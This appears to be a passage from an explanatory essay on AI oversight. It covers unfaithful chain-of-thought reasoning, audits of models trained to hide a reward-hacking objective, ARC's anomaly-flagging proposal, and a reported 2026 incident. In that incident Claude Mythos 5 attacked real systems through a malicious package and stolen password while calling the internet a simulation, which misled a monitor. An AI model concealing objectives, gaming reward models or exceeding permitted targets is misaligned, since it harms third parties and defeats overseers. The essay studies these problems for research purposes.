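Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on standard test questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. The model seems to have reached at least one of those answers for a reason its argument doesn't give.

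*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) turns these concerns into a definition of faithful reasoning. The prompt must influence the answer only through the chain of thought, which in Salmon's terms would screen off the prompt from the answer. Changing the chain of thought must also change the answer, since otherwise the model could have worked out the answer separately and written reasoning it didn't use.

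*Position* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to change whatever factor the model called decisive. Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans, and the model writes that it refused an applicant because of a missed payment. We can delete the missed payment and run the model again. If it now approves the loan, the stated reason passes the test. If it still refuses, the reason may be partly true, because a model that refuses anyone with either a low income or a missed payment would still refuse an applicant with a low income. Researchers therefore have to vary several factors together before they call a stated reason false.

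Stated reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning tends to be faithful, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in the reasoning to test whether they affect what follows, and relates the result to task difficulty.

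This is reassuring about hard tasks, but fewer tasks are hard for newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Auditing a model that hides its objective

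If a model might conceal its reasons, overseers need to know whether they could find them some other way. Marks and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by building a model with a hidden objective.

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as people would. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know any of this then investigated the model.

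Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective using behavioural tests, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed to discover it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data.

The successful explanation traced the model's odd habits to a common source, its tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour. It also used the training data to show where this tendency came from, which answers the overseer's version of the question "why does the model have this rule?" An accurate list of habits could have given no one a reason to expect a new one.

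*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that two models can share many visible habits and still behave differently in a new situation. The researchers rebuilt a model that had been trained to exploit a set of biases, but left five of the biases out of that training stage. A version that learned from pairs of better and worse answers also exploited the five omitted biases. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers generalised less well.

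After the rebuilt model was trained to conceal its objective, asking about the objective almost never revealed it. But Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films, urged people to vote or exploited other biases. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. This suggests that the behaviors share a mechanism, though in the original model the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers don't know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

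Later work repeated such audits with AI agents as auditors. An agent that Anthropic built solved the original puzzle in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when it could pool the findings of many runs. Success again depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data.

Interpretability tools have shown less of an advantage across a wider range of models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator different tools. The investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised the rate to 58%. It has another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tool. One of them, which pushed the model's internal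 activity towards honesty, lowered the rate to 22.3%.

Part of the trouble was that the investigator sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. The scoring was generous, since the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples. This is also a reason for caution about the original result, because real training data are unlikely to include documents that describe a model's hidden objective.

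Open misbehaviour is easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### Flagging what the usual explanation does not cover

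The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid relying on human auditors by having a computer find the explanation, which nobody would need to understand. ARC calls such an explanation a heuristic argument. It resembles a proof, except that two quantities can be treated as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

We can estimate the loan model's refusal rate with a short heuristic argument. Half of applicants have a low income, 40% have a missed payment, and the model refuses those with both. With no known link between the two, we multiply 0.5 by 0.4 and get 20%, which is correct. By the same reasoning, we would estimate that 25% of applicants have both a low income and the postcode flag, but 40% do. Once someone points out that low-income applicants cluster in those postcodes, we revise the estimate. A proof would have had to rule out every such connection in advance. Compact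 proofs had this problem when they had to assume that small errors in a network add up in the worst possible way.

To compare arguments, ARC adds how surprising the argument itself is to how surprising the behaviour remains for someone who accepts it. Here is a rough version, in bits, for a model's outputs on 1,000 loan applications.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
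|---|---|---|---|
| "The model refuses 20% of applicants" | about 0 | 722 | 722 |
| "It refuses people with all three flags" | 8 | 242 | 250 |
| "It refuses people with a low income and a missed payment" | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Eight bits are enough to specify one of the 256 possible rules for three yes/no flags. A list of all 1,000 outputs would also leave no uncertainty about them, but stating it would take hundreds of bits.

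ARC's plan for oversight then has three steps:

1. Collect cases in which people trust the model's behaviour.
2. Have a computer search for a heuristic argument that accounts for the behaviour in those cases.
3. Check whether the same argument accounts for each new output, and flag the output if it doesn't.

Suppose the lender runs the loan network with one hidden neuron, and the trusted cases all come from the old yes/no form. In those cases, each refusal happens because a low income and a missed payment together make the neuron output 1. Then an applicant with an adequate income and two missed payments fills in the new form. The neuron again outputs 1, and the network refuses. The output and the neuron's value look normal, but the argument for the earlier refusals relied on a low income, so the detector flags this refusal.

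In this example, the lender could have checked for entries it had never seen before. That check would not work for a language model, because almost every long prompt is new. ARC's method would have to ignore harmless novelty and flag only outputs that arise for a new reason. An argument as broad as "the network performed its arithmetic" would cover every output, so the method would never raise an alarm. If the argument were very narrow, the method would flag a well-behaved model whenever it solved an unfamiliar problem.

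Researchers have made progress on much smaller problems. In 2024, ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often language models with one to four layers would produce very rare outputs. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than running them on random inputs. Searching for inputs that trigger the output worked better still, and that method doesn't require an explanation of the network. A detector that could cover a large language model is still a proposal.

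### Why a model attacked real computers

Overseers have already had to use their existing tools to explain serious misbehaviour. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

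In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was told to hack a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked a password that the model used to enter a real company's database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures.

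In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, covering four incidents, and withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own statements. Its new explanation was that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and was reckless about possible harm. As evidence, the researchers used the chain of thought, the model's answers to follow-up questions, its internal activity, and reruns from edited transcripts.

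To test for bias, researchers took each result the model had received during the incident and showed it separately to new copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the mistake.

Editing the transcripts applies Woodward's test for causes to an agent. If the belief in a simulation explained the attack, weakening that belief should have changed what the model did.

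| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | At one point, mentions that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the live public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before it acted | It stopped 90% of the time |
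| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It engaged the real system in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | The rate fell to about 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note prohibiting access | The rate fell to zero |

The results show that the two models attacked for different reasons. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, and whether it had permission affected what it did. Doubting that it was in a simulation did not stop Mythos 5, but an unambiguous statement that the target was real did. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore played some part, but doesn't explain why it continued after acknowledging that the target might be real. The reminder's effect faded, which suggests that the model's own recent actions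 also led it to continue.

The evidence from inside the model was weaker. A tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences suggested that the model represented its surroundings as real during 44 of the 234 actions in which its text called them simulated. The tool's output can be fabricated, so Anthropic treats this result as only suggestive. Its researchers say they trust the chain of thought and follow-up answers most because they have the most experience with them. But the first explanation came from the chain of thought, and the copies and edited transcripts seem to have done more to overturn it.

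A model's chain of thought could also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the chain of thought led it to judge that no real harm was occurring. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The researchers explained the attack, but they found no single cause in training for the tendency behind it. They think that leaving out some exercises in respecting limits probably contributed. They also cannot say with confidence what newer models will do. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they correctly described the situation as a simulation, so the results do not show how often they would attack a real system.

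### Whether looking inside can be reliable enough

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need something like a brain scan for AI that could reveal dangerous tendencies a model's behaviour might not show. He set 2027 as the target for interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model. The case for interpretability is strongest for models that recognise when they are being tested or have learned to hide an objective, because their behaviour may then reveal little.

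Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and that failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda did not think other known methods could be highly reliable either, and recommended interpretability as one safeguard among several.

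Nanda's team acted on these doubts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems where it can measure progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could detect when it was being tested. There, directly adjusting the model's internal activity was more effective than complex methods.

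Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity for misbehaviour they don't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. Lindsey's main reasons are that the need is urgent and that reading models' outputs may reveal less in future. Lindsey does not claim that full understanding is impossible, and recent evidence that single neurons are readable gives the pursuit of it a better starting point than it had when Nanda wrote. But reading a model's parts is not yet a reliable way to test for hidden objectives, and researchers can still find several circuits that explain the same output.

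A large enough blind trial could settle the dispute. Some auditors would have full access to the models' internals, and others would have the same time, computing power and training data but no internal access. Before anyone ran the tests, both groups would have to predict in writing what each model would do in situations it had never faced. The trial would also need models without faults, to measure false alarms, and models whose faults arose in ordinary training, because planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

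Auditors must be tested on many models to support a claim of high reliability. If they examined 300 independent faulty models and missed none, we could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1% of models of that kind. A perfect score on all 56 models in *AuditBench* would show only that they would miss fewer than about 5%, and many of those models share the same behaviours, so they are not independent. If the auditors with internal access came close to such reliability and the others did not, Amodei would be right about what interpretability can do. If both groups missed the same faults, Nanda's doubts would be justified.

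Nobody has 300 models with known natural faults. A smaller version could start with the models from the 2026 incidents. Auditors who had not heard about the attacks could examine Mythos 5 and predict what it would do if a hacking test accidentally gave it access to the internet.
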